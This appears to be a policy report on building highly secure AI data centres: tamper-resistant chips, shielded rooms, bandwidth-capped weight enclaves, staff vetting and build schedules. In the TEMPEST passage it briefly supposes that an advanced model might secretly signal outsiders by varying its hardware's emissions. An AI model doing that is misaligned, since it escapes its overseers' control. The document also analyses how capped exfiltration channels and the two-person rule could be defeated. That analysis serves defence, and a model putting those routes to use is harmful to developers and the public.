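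Nevo wants the US government to help with the hardest part. It already has some anti-tamper technology that it has been reluctant to share, and he proposes licensing or releasing this technology to chip companies. He also calls for publicly funded research to bring new protections to at least level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. At that level, a component has worked in realistic conditions, but no one is selling it. If his two-to-three-year programme reached only level 5, chip companies would still have to take the new protections through architecture, design and manufacture.

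### Suppliers, inspection and second sources

These features all assume that the factory makes the chip its designers intended. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. In *Tessera*, the manufacturer may either generate a chip's secret key or inject it. An injected key has existed outside the chip, where an attacker in the factory might copy it.

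The draft mostly applies existing US guidance on supply-chain risk. The buyer keeps an inventory of its suppliers, ranks them by how critical they are, and assesses them continuously. It buys from lists of approved manufacturers, writes security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors, and extends its checks three tiers down the supply chain. People who can alter the hardware during development are screened. Each of these steps needs cooperation from companies that the AI developer may never have dealt with, and some will have little reason to share their records with a distant customer.

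Inspection provides a second check. The draft mentions X-ray examination, materials analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterwards. These methods can reveal counterfeits and crude changes, but a careful attacker can evade them. If someone swaps ten chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the buyer examines 1,000 at random, the chance of the sample including any altered chip is only about 10 per cent. If the attacker changed the design itself, every chip would carry the alteration and examining one would be enough, but the inspectors would have to find a few changed circuits among billions of transistors. A backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal could also pass ordinary tests.

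Having a second supplier helps less with accelerators than with most other equipment. For encrypted traffic between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so an attacker has to defeat both. A developer cannot chain accelerators this way, because the weights are readable in whichever chip is using them. If it buys from two accelerator companies, both products have to be secure, because the attacker can target the weaker one. A second supplier mainly lets the developer keep working if it finds that one company's chips are compromised.

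Having few suppliers slows assurance. A developer that rejects a chip may have only one or two alternatives, each with its own missing features and design cycle. To switch, it would have to adapt its software and repeat the security tests. Competing accelerators may also come from the same factory, in which case changing brands would not remove the risk. The draft accepts that market constraints may rule out a diverse supply and calls for other safeguards in that case.

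Governments have options that companies lack. The US Trusted Foundry programme approves chip suppliers for sensitive government work, but a private company can use it only as a government contractor. Nevo proposes that the Commerce Department map the whole supply chain for AI hardware, including shipping routes where someone might tamper with a delivery. He also suggests strategic reserves of critical components. A reserve of vetted accelerators could spare a developer a long wait in an emergency, but the chips would soon fall behind newer ones, and the government would have to keep replacing them.

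### Doing without new silicon

If new chips take years, tighter control of software might do the same job on the chips a developer already has. *AI Security Priorities* gives this idea some support, advising practitioners to build on what existing hardware can do rather than wait for features that may come later. The SL5 draft also offers an alternative that requires no help from the chip company.

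The alternative is to fuse many kernels, the small programs that run on an accelerator, into one larger program. A model normally runs as a long sequence of kernels that the host starts one by one, so a compromised host can rearrange them. Fusing them leaves the host few pieces to rearrange. Developers can also verify that neither the fused program nor any permitted combination of such programs can leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues think this approach is promising but may be complicated to implement.

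Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses the same problem in firmware. The accelerator controls its own memory and checks that operations run in an approved order, so the owner doesn't have to trust the host's processor. Although this needs no new circuits, an AI developer could not add it to a chip it had bought without the manufacturer's cooperation, because an SL5 accelerator accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

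Fused kernels avoid that dependence, but they solve only one of the problems. A verified program doesn't stop a compromised host from reading the accelerator's memory directly if the hardware allows it, and it doesn't protect against a tap on an unencrypted link or a laboratory attack on the chip. The system must also check that the accelerator runs only the verified program, and on Blackwell that check depends on the host's processor.

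Strict limits on the data leaving an isolated network could make up for some of these weaknesses, because an attacker who reads the weights still has to get them out. Protecting the weights would then depend more on physical security and trustworthy staff, since an insider who can remove a machine or carry out a storage device may be able to bypass the network.

Verification is easiest in a facility that runs one finished model, because engineers only have to check a small set of programs once. Researchers who train and modify models change their code constantly, and each change would need a new round of verification. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings. Verified software can make an early, restricted facility safer, but until someone shows that these checks are feasible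 for research, a developer that wants to do its research at SL5 has to ask for better chips before the designs are final.

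## Buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff

A secure chip cannot stop an engineer from photographing a screen or walking out with a storage drive. It may also give off faint radio signals that a listener on the other side of a wall can interpret. The draft SL5 standard deals with these problems through building design, network layout and rules about who may enter.

### Rooms built for secrets

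The US government handles its most sensitive intelligence in special rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Thiergart and colleagues adapt the rules for building them, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), for AI. They divide a site into Red Zones, where people and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Every machine on the SL5 network and every desk where someone uses the network must be in a Red Zone, even if the desk is in a San Francisco office far from the data centre.

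The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that blocks sound, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors with sensors to detect anyone slipping in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A data centre that runs around the clock can't lock its servers away, so the five-minute rule would presumably apply, and a remote site would then need its own guards.

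The TEMPEST measures deal with leaks through radio waves and power lines. Metal shielding surrounds the room, dedicated equipment smooths the power supply so nobody can infer the machines' activity from it, and every device connects by cable. Phones, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned. Servers that hold the weights also go into shielded racks that cut signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues also want these racks because an advanced model might learn to communicate secretly with someone outside by varying its hardware's emissions.

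Between buildings, traffic from the most sensitive systems has to travel in hardened, alarmed conduit even when it is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

The draft doesn't settle how much shielding the racks need, or whether the machines holding the weights need their own rack, room or building. A developer worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys could follow fewer of the ICD 705 rules than one that fears sabotage or the loss of research ideas. These choices could greatly change the cost of a site, and an architect would want them settled before drawing the floor plan.

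### An isolated network with a narrow exit

Within the air-gapped SL5 network, a second barrier surrounds the machines that read the weights directly, whether to train a model, run it or study its inner workings. Thiergart and colleagues call this inner area a Weight Enclave. It runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers work in the wider SL5 network, send code and queries into the enclave, and receive results.

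Those results leave through a connection whose speed is limited by hardware, so the limit should hold even if an attacker has taken over the computers inside the enclave undetected. The draft sets no figure, and each organisation is supposed to choose a limit that would make copying its weights impractically slow.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the cap is 1 megabit per second. Sending the whole file would take about 185 days, compared with less than half an hour over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second.

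But 185 days may not be long enough, because an OC5 operation can last several years and the attacker could wait for the transfer to finish. The attacker might also compress the weights to a quarter of their size and accept a somewhat worse model, which would reduce the time to 46 days. However, legitimate results use the same connection, so a thief who takes all of its capacity will be noticed quickly. A thief who takes only a tenth to stay hidden would need about five years for the uncompressed file. The cap therefore works best with close accounting of what leaves the enclave, which the draft also calls for.

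The cap also restricts the developer. At roughly four bytes per token of text, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 copies of a model that each write 100 tokens per second. To send out the work of 30,000 copies, the developer would have to raise the cap a hundredfold, and a thief could then copy the full weights in less than two days.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. This assumption may come under strain in the very situation they have in mind, a laboratory whose models do most of its research. They suggest several ways to save bandwidth:

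- removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave
- combining results inside and sending out only the summary
- moving systems that handle a lot of data into the enclave
- having the best model write a high-level plan, which weaker models outside then carry out

The calculation also assumes that the capped connection is the only way out. Data centres usually have a separate management network that lets operators restart or repair servers remotely. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, lists management networks among the routes by which attackers could remove weights, along with the main network and covert channels. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the strictest class of protection for management networks and similar care for the places that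 store checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

A limit on how fast data can leave the network can't protect research ideas, because they take up very little space. RAND points out in its study of algorithmic insights that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To protect these ideas, a developer has to rely on the sealed rooms and the people inside them.

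### Training at more than one site

Developers can spread the training of a large model over several data centres, for example when no single site has enough electricity. In the simplest method, each site trains on different data and then sends the others an update about as large as the model. The sites combine the updates and start the next step. A training run can repeat this exchange many thousands of times.

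The SL5 draft makes this very difficult. It requires each Weight Enclave to be in a single facility and bars direct network connections between enclaves at different facilities. Anything too large for the capped exit must travel on encrypted storage devices. At the speed in the example above, a single update would take half a year to send through that exit.

A courier who delivers 2 terabytes on drives once a day moves as much data as a steady connection of 185 megabits per second. But one delivery a day allows only 100 exchanges in a 100-day training run. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily deliveries for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. They call the idea speculative and accept that training across sites may otherwise prove infeasible. Daily deliveries might suit reinforcement learning because each site can spend a long time generating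 attempts before it needs an update.

The courier also creates a new risk, because staff would routinely carry a large file out of the enclave, which the cap is meant to prevent. Encryption protects a stolen drive only as long as the thief can't get the key.

A developer that can't make this work needs one site with enough power, cooling and floor space for its largest training run. It would have to decide the site's capacity when it chooses the land and orders the electricity supply, probably years before it knows how large the run will be.

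### Building it in or adding it later

A company that turns a working data hall into a Red Zone has to line the walls, floor and ceiling with shielding, so it must first move at least some of the machines. Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses the boundary needs a fitting that lets air, water or power through but keeps radio signals in. An AI data centre has far more of these crossings than an office because its chips use so much electricity and produce so much heat. The company must also build mantraps, reroute cables and find room for guards. Chips worth a great deal of money may sit idle during the work.

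Even small changes to a secure room can be difficult. Adamo Security's *What Issues do SCIFs Face in Relation to ADA Compliance?* describes entrances too small for wheelchair users. The contractor says that fixing such an entrance requires completely renovating the space and could interrupt the work inside. Lowering a SCIF door's handle would probably mean buying a new door.

NAVFAC's *SCIF and SAPF Construction* (2022), training material from the US Navy's building command, says that an accrediting official must approve the construction security plan before anyone awards the building contract. A company that later wants official approval for an ordinary building has missed that step, and would also have to convince inspectors that nobody hid anything in the structure while unvetted workers were putting it up.

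Published times for secure government facilities vary widely, and most come from companies that sell related services.

| Source | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adamo Security, contractor | Very rarely less than 6 months | The smallest projects, from bidding to moving in |
| Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF*, contractor | Up to 7 months | Accreditation review by the Defense Intelligence Agency |
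| Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), consultancy | 6 to 18 months | Accreditation of most SCIFs, without planning or construction |
| Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*, trade magazine | 24 to 36 months | Described as the new estimate for accreditation |

The last two rows contradict each other if "accreditation" means the same thing in both. Area Development's figure may also include planning and construction, which would explain most of the gap. One to three years seems a fair planning range for a sizeable secure room. A shielded hall full of AI servers could take longer because few builders have made one.

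Ordinary AI data centres don't need this approval, so a developer used to commercial projects has to add these months to the usual building time. The SL5 draft avoids the wait for a government inspector by letting the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the building. But a manager under pressure to open a site has a reason to overlook faults, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

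IAPS argues that the current building boom makes this urgent. US data centre operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and IAPS says the sites are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It says that building security in at the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way. A company may replace its chips after a few years, but it keeps the same walls, cable routes and distance to the fence for much longer. Asher Brass Gershovich, who co-wrote the IAPS study, also worked on RAND's study of algorithmic insights, so this is another opinion from the small group of people behind the other estimates.

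The argument is convincing for any site that will one day hold the most sensitive models. It is weaker for the building boom as a whole, because a developer may need only one or two SL5 sites and could use its other data centres for less sensitive work. Conversion would also be much cheaper if shielded racks were enough without a shielded hall. The greatest danger is that a developer can't convert the only site it has that is large enough for its next training run.

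Current guidance does little to change what builders do. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary of a NIST draft, data centres should "sometimes" use air gaps, in order to protect training data. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered a plan for advanced AI computing facilities with high security requirements. These would serve the government's own national security work, but private builders could learn from them.

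### Who may enter

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job in the company to one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5), based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The obligations become stricter with each level.

| Level | Vetting | Obligations that start here | Monitoring and entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form | Standard confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits; escort in Red Zones |
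| SenL-3 | Background disclosure form | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring; escort in Red Zones |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Notice of travel; acceptance of two-person approval | Closer monitoring; escort in Red Zones |
| SenL-5 | Form, plus interviews with the person and their references | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving the company | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems; entry without an escort |

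The disclosure form is modeled on Standard Form 86, the questionnaire that applicants for a US security clearance fill in. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone changes jobs or monitoring turns up a problem. With 500 people at the top level, it would do about 460 rescreenings a year.

Even SenL-5 staff may not be alone in a Red Zone, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Any sensitive operation on the weights needs two approvals, at least one of them from a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce the approval rule by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit both people, or recruit one and trick the other into approving something harmful.

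The entry rule could prove very burdensome. SenL-5 is meant for custodians of the weights, who should be few. But only SenL-5 staff may enter Red Zones without an escort, and the whole SL5 network is inside Red Zones, including the part where researchers do their everyday work. Read literally, the draft requires a laboratory with hundreds of researchers to vet most of them as custodians or have custodians escort them. Vetting most of them would weaken the idea of a small trusted group, and escorting them would waste the custodians' time. A later version may need a separate entry rule for Red Zones that contain no weights.

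A recent criminal case shows why designers take such precautions. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the article, he had been talking regularly to a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted to hire him for an AI business in Saudi Arabia. If the charges are true, a rule requiring staff to report foreign contacts might have given the company an earlier warning, but only if he had obeyed it or somebody had checked.

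### What a private employer can't find out

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes how government vetting works. An agency checks federal law-enforcement and financial databases, an investigator examines records and may interview the applicant and others, and a trained official decides whether the risk is acceptable. Automated checks for matters such as terrorism, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity then continue for as long as the person holds the position.

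To vet staff, an AI company can use only the sources that private employers may lawfully use. It can find a bankruptcy or a false degree, but someone a foreign intelligence service has trained for the job may have a spotless public record. Any evidence against such a person is probably in a government's intelligence files.

State law limits private checks further. Most leading US laboratories have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and get written permission. The candidate may also request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said in Senate testimony cited by Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A foreign agent could request the report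 and learn what the investigators had found. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether the monitoring they want is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

About 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the US were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to figures Just Security cites from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The SL5 draft has no settled method for vetting non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

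Governments may resort to cruder rules if companies can't assess people individually. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide and shut out its foreign employees, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security argues for judging people by their contacts and conduct, with the strictest checks reserved for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Most staff would face much less scrutiny than under the SL5 draft, which calls for full background disclosure from everybody.

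Government clearances would provide better information, but they take months. ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances, reports these averages for employees of defence contractors:

| Clearance | Initiation | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

Other official figures differ because they count different cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for a Top Secret investigation, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites 206 days for the whole process in early 2025, again excluding the slowest tenth, against a goal of 114. Intelligence agencies take longer with their own recruits,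 averaging 9 to 12 months according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found inaccurate and incomplete data in the official statistics, so all these figures are approximate.

About 80 per cent of federal workers and contractors being vetted can start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision. The SL5 draft also allows provisional access, with extra controls. Provisional access would be a poor solution for a custodian of the weights, because that person could do the damage before the investigators finish.

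A company also can't apply for clearances on its own. A government agency has to sponsor the applicant or let a cleared contractor do so, and the person must need classified information for the job. For an AI company, this probably means a classified contract and a review of any foreign ownership. ExecutiveGov's *MITRE Study* reports, from a study of 105 organisations, that such reviews can routinely take more than 40 weeks. If the company had to finish that review before its first employee could apply for a Top Secret clearance, the two steps together would take about 17 months.

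Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, and nobody has published a test that would settle it. The best argument that it can is that the rest of the system is designed on the assumption that some insiders will be disloyal. The bandwidth cap and the two-person rule limit what one bad employee can do, and even government clearances have failed to keep spies out of intelligence agencies. But if a company's vetting can't detect trained agents, a state with several years to prepare could place two of them and get around the two-person rule. Private vetting is probably enough against criminals and disgruntled staff, but against OC5 attackers it looks inadequate without at least some information from the government.

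The White House memorandum told agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, and says these may include help with personnel vetting and data-centre security. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive findings to itself and only recommend whether to give a person access. This would also ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules. But the memorandum doesn't commit agencies to helping with vetting or security, so developers can't count on that help when they plan.

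### What it does to a researcher's day

In an ordinary laboratory, a researcher studying what happens inside a model when it answers a question might open a programming session on a machine that has the weights, try something, look at the result and change a line, perhaps fifty times in a morning. At an SL5 site, she leaves her phone outside and goes through a mantrap to a windowless room. Interactive programming is banned in the enclave, so she writes a complete program in the wider network, submits it for testing and signing, and waits. The results may exceed the limit on data leaving the enclave, in which case she has to write another program to analyse them inside. Any new public dataset she needs must first be screened in an isolated staging area.

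There is little evidence on how much research would slow down. In July 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that OpenAI had begun to restrict sensitive projects to approved staff and develop some of them on offline systems. It said the restrictions had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. These measures were far milder than SL5. NDTV quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. The same article reports that an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August, so security can also take up much of engineers' time.

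The draft saves time mainly by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves. In the wider SL5 network, researchers can test ideas quickly on less sensitive models, and code can run in a confined environment before full human review. Staff can also work from secure offices in the cities where they live instead of moving to a distant data centre.

This helps most with work that doesn't involve the best model. Research on the best model itself, including much of the work on making it safe, still has to wait for testing and signing, and is still subject to limits on what can leave the enclave. The burden may shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, since windowless rooms and phone bans don't affect software. But the laboratory would then have far more code to check, and would have to either accept delays from human review or trust automated reviewers that an attacker could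 try to fool.

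## What sets the total time and what could shorten it

Secure chips, shielded halls and vetted staff can each take more than a year, but a developer can work on all of them at once. The project will take at least as long as its longest chain of tasks that must be done in order, which engineers call the critical path. A delay to any task on this path delays the whole project by the same amount.

### A worked schedule

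Suppose a developer decides today to build one SL5 site for training and research, on land that already has a grid connection. The schedule below uses published estimates where they exist. It allows 30 months for the chip, which is within the range of 18 months to four years that leading firms give for developing resistance to state-level tampering. It allows two years for the hall and 17 months for staffing, which covers an ownership review followed by Top Secret clearances. It also allows six months for activation, which is the SL5 Task Force's target.

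Electrical equipment also has long lead times. Jhaveri's *The AI data center bill of materials* gives roughly 80 to 210 weeks for large power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, compared with 8 to 16 weeks for AI chips in some sales channels. The example allows 30 months, or about 130 weeks. The times for requirements, manufacture, software and testing are guesses.

| Task | Has to wait for | Months needed | Runs from month | Spare months |
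|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the requirements for chips, hall and network | Nothing | 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 |
| Develop a chip with stronger tamper protection | Requirements | 30 | 6 to 36 | 0 |
| Manufacture, deliver and inspect the chips | Chip development | 6 | 36 to 42 | 0 |
| Obtain transformers and switchgear | Requirements | 30 | 6 to 36 | 6 |
| Build the shielded hall | Requirements | 24 | 6 to 30 | 12 |
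| Write and verify the software | Requirements | 24 | 6 to 30 | 12 |
| Find a government sponsor and clear the staff | Nothing | 17 | 0 to 17 | 25 |
| Install everything and test it against attack | All of the above | 6 | 42 to 48 | 0 |
| Activate full protection | Testing | 6 | 48 to 54 | 0 |

These tasks would take 149 months, or more than twelve years, if done one after another. Because much of the work runs in parallel, the site reaches full protection after 54 months. The critical path goes through the requirements, the chip, the tests and activation. The 54-month total is close to RAND's five years, but it doesn't independently support that figure, because different guesses would change the total. The project would take four to six years, depending on where the chip's development time falls within its range.

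If the developer pays its builders to finish the hall in one year instead of two, the hall stands empty for two years while the chips are on their way, and full protection still arrives in month 54. Cutting a year from chip development saves only six months, because the transformers don't arrive until month 36 and the project then has to wait for them. To save more, the developer has to speed up both chip development and transformer delivery.

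Jhaveri warns that the critical path of an AI data centre is often hidden in the "boring" parts, and the grid connection is one example. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* puts the wait for grid power at four to seven years in many core AI markets, though it is an investor newsletter, so the figure deserves some caution. PwC's *Full stack data center orchestrator* cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis in which the median project built in 2025 took 61 months from grid request to commercial operation, up from 22 months in 2008. Those projects are probably power plants, not data centres. If a connection requested in month 6 took five years, the developer in the example would not reach full protection until month 78, however early the chip was ready.

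But developers also need power for their ordinary data centres. A developer that sets aside a site it is already connecting can avoid most of this wait, as long as it decides before fixing the floor plan.

The path also changes if the developer doesn't need a new chip. RAND's purpose-built centre for running finished models uses off-the-shelf computing hardware, according to a passage from its August 2026 study that IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) quotes in a 2026 report on automated AI research. Without the chip development, the example takes 48 months, and the transformers determine the total. If the electrical equipment is also already in place, it takes 42 months, and the hall and the software finish together. Dropping the chip would therefore save about as much time as any effort to develop it faster.

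### What money can buy and what it can't

Companies pay to finish projects sooner. Ambition Capital reports that the data-centre developer QTS paid $55.1 million to bring one project forward by four months, or nearly $14 million a month. An SL5 developer could hire more engineers to write and verify software. It could also build a second hall in case the first fails inspection, or fund two chip designs and use whichever works. These duplicates mostly limit the delay if something fails, and do less to shorten the schedule when all goes well.

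Ordering equipment with long lead times early may be the best use of money. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI's Supply Chain Problem* argues that when lead times are long and demand is uncertain, the decisive choice is how much capacity to build, which is made years before anyone places an order. In the example, a developer that orders transformers in month 0 gets them in month 30. It can then benefit from a faster chip, but it risks owning transformers of the wrong size.

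Only a government can remove some of the delays. *Compute in America*, a talk about building secure AI clusters in the United States, says permits are slow because agencies at every level spend extra time protecting their decisions against lawsuits. It proposes "special compute zones" as a remedy. Thiergart suggested in 2025 that companies that reach a certain security level could get exemptions from building regulations. She also called US clearance processes too slow to be workable for the AI industry.

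Faster clearances would not bring the end date forward in the example, since the staff have 25 months to spare. Access to classified anti-tamper techniques could, by shortening the chip work. But the chip company's engineers may need clearances to see those techniques. If they can't start work until they're cleared, the 17 months of vetting move onto the critical path, and speeding up clearances becomes one of the most useful things a government can do.

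Money and authority can do little to speed up chip manufacturing once a design has gone to the factory, or to speed up the testing that builds trust in a system. Suppose a team of government hackers attacks a pilot site every quarter. If the first exercise finds a flaw and the repaired system has to survive two more, those exercises take another six months. A larger team would find more flaws in each exercise, but it could not imitate a spy who spends three years working toward a trusted job.

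The easiest way to save time may be to agree sooner on what to build, because every other technical task waits for that decision. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a structured process for designing a secure data centre with fixed software, no networking and minimal staff on site. The slides contrast getting executives to agree on a strategy in two days with taking two months. They also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited upside. This is one team's account of its own method, but a developer could try it at almost no cost.

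### A national programme

Nevo's proposal, which the think tank IFP published in 2025, tries to put money and authority behind all these tasks at once. The White House National Security Council and its Office of Science and Technology Policy would lead the effort and coordinate the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation. The work falls into five areas:

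- **Hardware:** anti-tamper technology, research on secure chips, and government test sites where specialists attack AI hardware
- **Software:** audits of the code that AI companies depend on, automated rewriting of insecure programs, and formal verification that non-specialists can use
- **Personnel:** screening designed for AI companies, possibly with changes to employment law, for which the rules at the US nuclear regulator offer a precedent
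- **Facilities:** a feasibility study, pilot sites and then full-scale data centres
- **Shared operations:** quarterly attack exercises, and an intelligence programme devoted to threats against AI systems

The pilot facilities would run finished models but would not do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Engineers would use the facilities to test individual SL5 components and train staff. The facilities would also handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house any model found after training to need much better protection.

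Full-scale construction would follow only if the prototypes succeed. The government would own these sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo expects the full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars.

RAND's estimates for inference centres, as reported by IFP, are far lower, at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. For $20 billion, a government could buy about 60 of the larger ones. Most of the gap presumably comes from size and purpose, since a site that can train a frontier model needs far more chips and power than one that runs finished models. A government could therefore afford the pilots long before it settled the debate over the full-scale sites.

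Building a pilot first adds to the total time if work on the full-scale hall can't start until the pilot has passed its tests. To save time, a programme could buy land, power equipment and an ordinary building shell while the pilot is still running, and leave the shielding and internal layout until the results are in. It would have to redo some work if the pilot showed that the layout was wrong.

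Work has begun on parts of this. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists them among the agency's tasks. The programme of NIST's workshop on 22 and 23 July 2026 included Thiergart's SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3, and AI705, which the SL5 team adapted from the government's rules for secure rooms.

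NIST then published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), on 27 July and took comments until 25 September. The draft covers the computing environment and, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. So a year after the Action Plan, NIST's draft still did not cover the long-lead items other than computing equipment, and it is voluntary for private companies.

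Some work on sites and prototypes is also under way. In 2025 the Department of Energy asked for information on putting AI infrastructure on its land, and RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025) responds to that request. The categories the paper addresses mostly concern energy and interest in a solicitation, so we learn little from the request about security against state attackers. According to her profile at MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, with 2028 as the goal. The profile doesn't describe any results.

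No government SL5 pilot seems to be under way. IFP's 2026 report still recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype SL4 or SL5 cluster in a government facility. It also says that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5. Classified work could be further along, but companies that don't know about it can't include it in their plans.

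### Could a crash programme do it?

People who think the work could go much faster often point to wartime projects such as the Manhattan Project. It exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, about 34 months after General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942. The project saved time by building plants for different methods of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium, at the same time, before anyone knew which would work.

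That is 20 months less than the worked schedule, for a project with much deeper scientific unknowns. If a government gave SL5 the same priority, it could put AI chips at the front of the factory queue, override permit requirements and fund competing designs. Under those conditions, three years looks possible even without prior preparation, so treating five years as a fixed minimum is too pessimistic.

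But the Manhattan Project is a bad precedent for keeping secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. Groves knew the bomb worked as soon as it exploded, but Fuchs did not confess until January 1950. A crash programme for SL5 would be trying to speed up security, which the Manhattan Project got wrong, and would have no test as clear as an explosion to show whether it had succeeded.

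Companies can also build commercial data centres faster when they drop some requirements. Meta, for example, has put AI servers in tent-like structures to get them running sooner. Very little of the time saved this way would carry over to a secure facility, which needs windowless, soundproof rooms with radio shielding.

### Moving the weights to the government

A government could also skip most of the construction by moving the weights into a facility it already has. This could be quick if the aim is only to store the model, because a few terabytes of weights fit on a small number of encrypted drives and governments already have vaults for secrets. But the developer would have to delete every other copy and stop using the model.

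Running the model is much harder. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority state operations. A secure government building may lack the room and electricity for thousands of AI chips. His feasibility study would look for government and commercial buildings that could be converted. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) treats reuse of existing infrastructure as key to meeting AI's demand for power, though such a building needs more than power.

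Suppose the government finds a shielded hall with enough power and cleared staff, and uses off-the-shelf chips. Suppose also that the software takes only a year because it runs one finished model and never changes. With the other durations from the worked schedule, full protection would take 30 months. If the government had already built and tested the facility, only the transfer and activation would remain. This is partly why IFP recommends a prototype cluster, to which a company could move very sensitive weights if necessary.

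Even then, an emergency move has two weaknesses. A state may have copied the weights while they were still on the company's ordinary systems, and better security can't undo that theft. The company would also need somewhere to keep training and studying models. If its researchers kept developing the successor on the old network, the government would be protecting only the older model, and attackers could target the new one.

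### AI systems as security engineers

AI, which Groves did not have, could shorten the work. IFP reports that in one open-ended research project on AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. It also cites Project Glasswing, in which defenders use advanced models to find and patch flaws in critical software, and a US government programme that gives 30 days of early access to new models. Defenders who get access to a model before attackers do can fix some flaws while the attackers still have weaker tools.

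The gains should be largest in software. Nevo notes that a leading AI company can have up to billions of lines of code, far too many for people to check by hand. The Great Refactor, a proposal IFP describes, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical open-source code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of flaws. Even so, it aims to secure the most important libraries before 2030.

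In the worked schedule, developing the software faster would not by itself shorten the total time. If AI cut that task from 24 months to six, the code would be finished two and a half years before the chips were ready. AI could help more by speeding up chip design, or by proving that programs for existing chips can't leak the weights. If such proofs became easy enough to produce, a developer might be able to do without some of the new hardware features and finish sooner. The proofs would not protect a chip that someone has opened in a laboratory, however. AI also can't make concrete set faster or electrical transformers arrive sooner.

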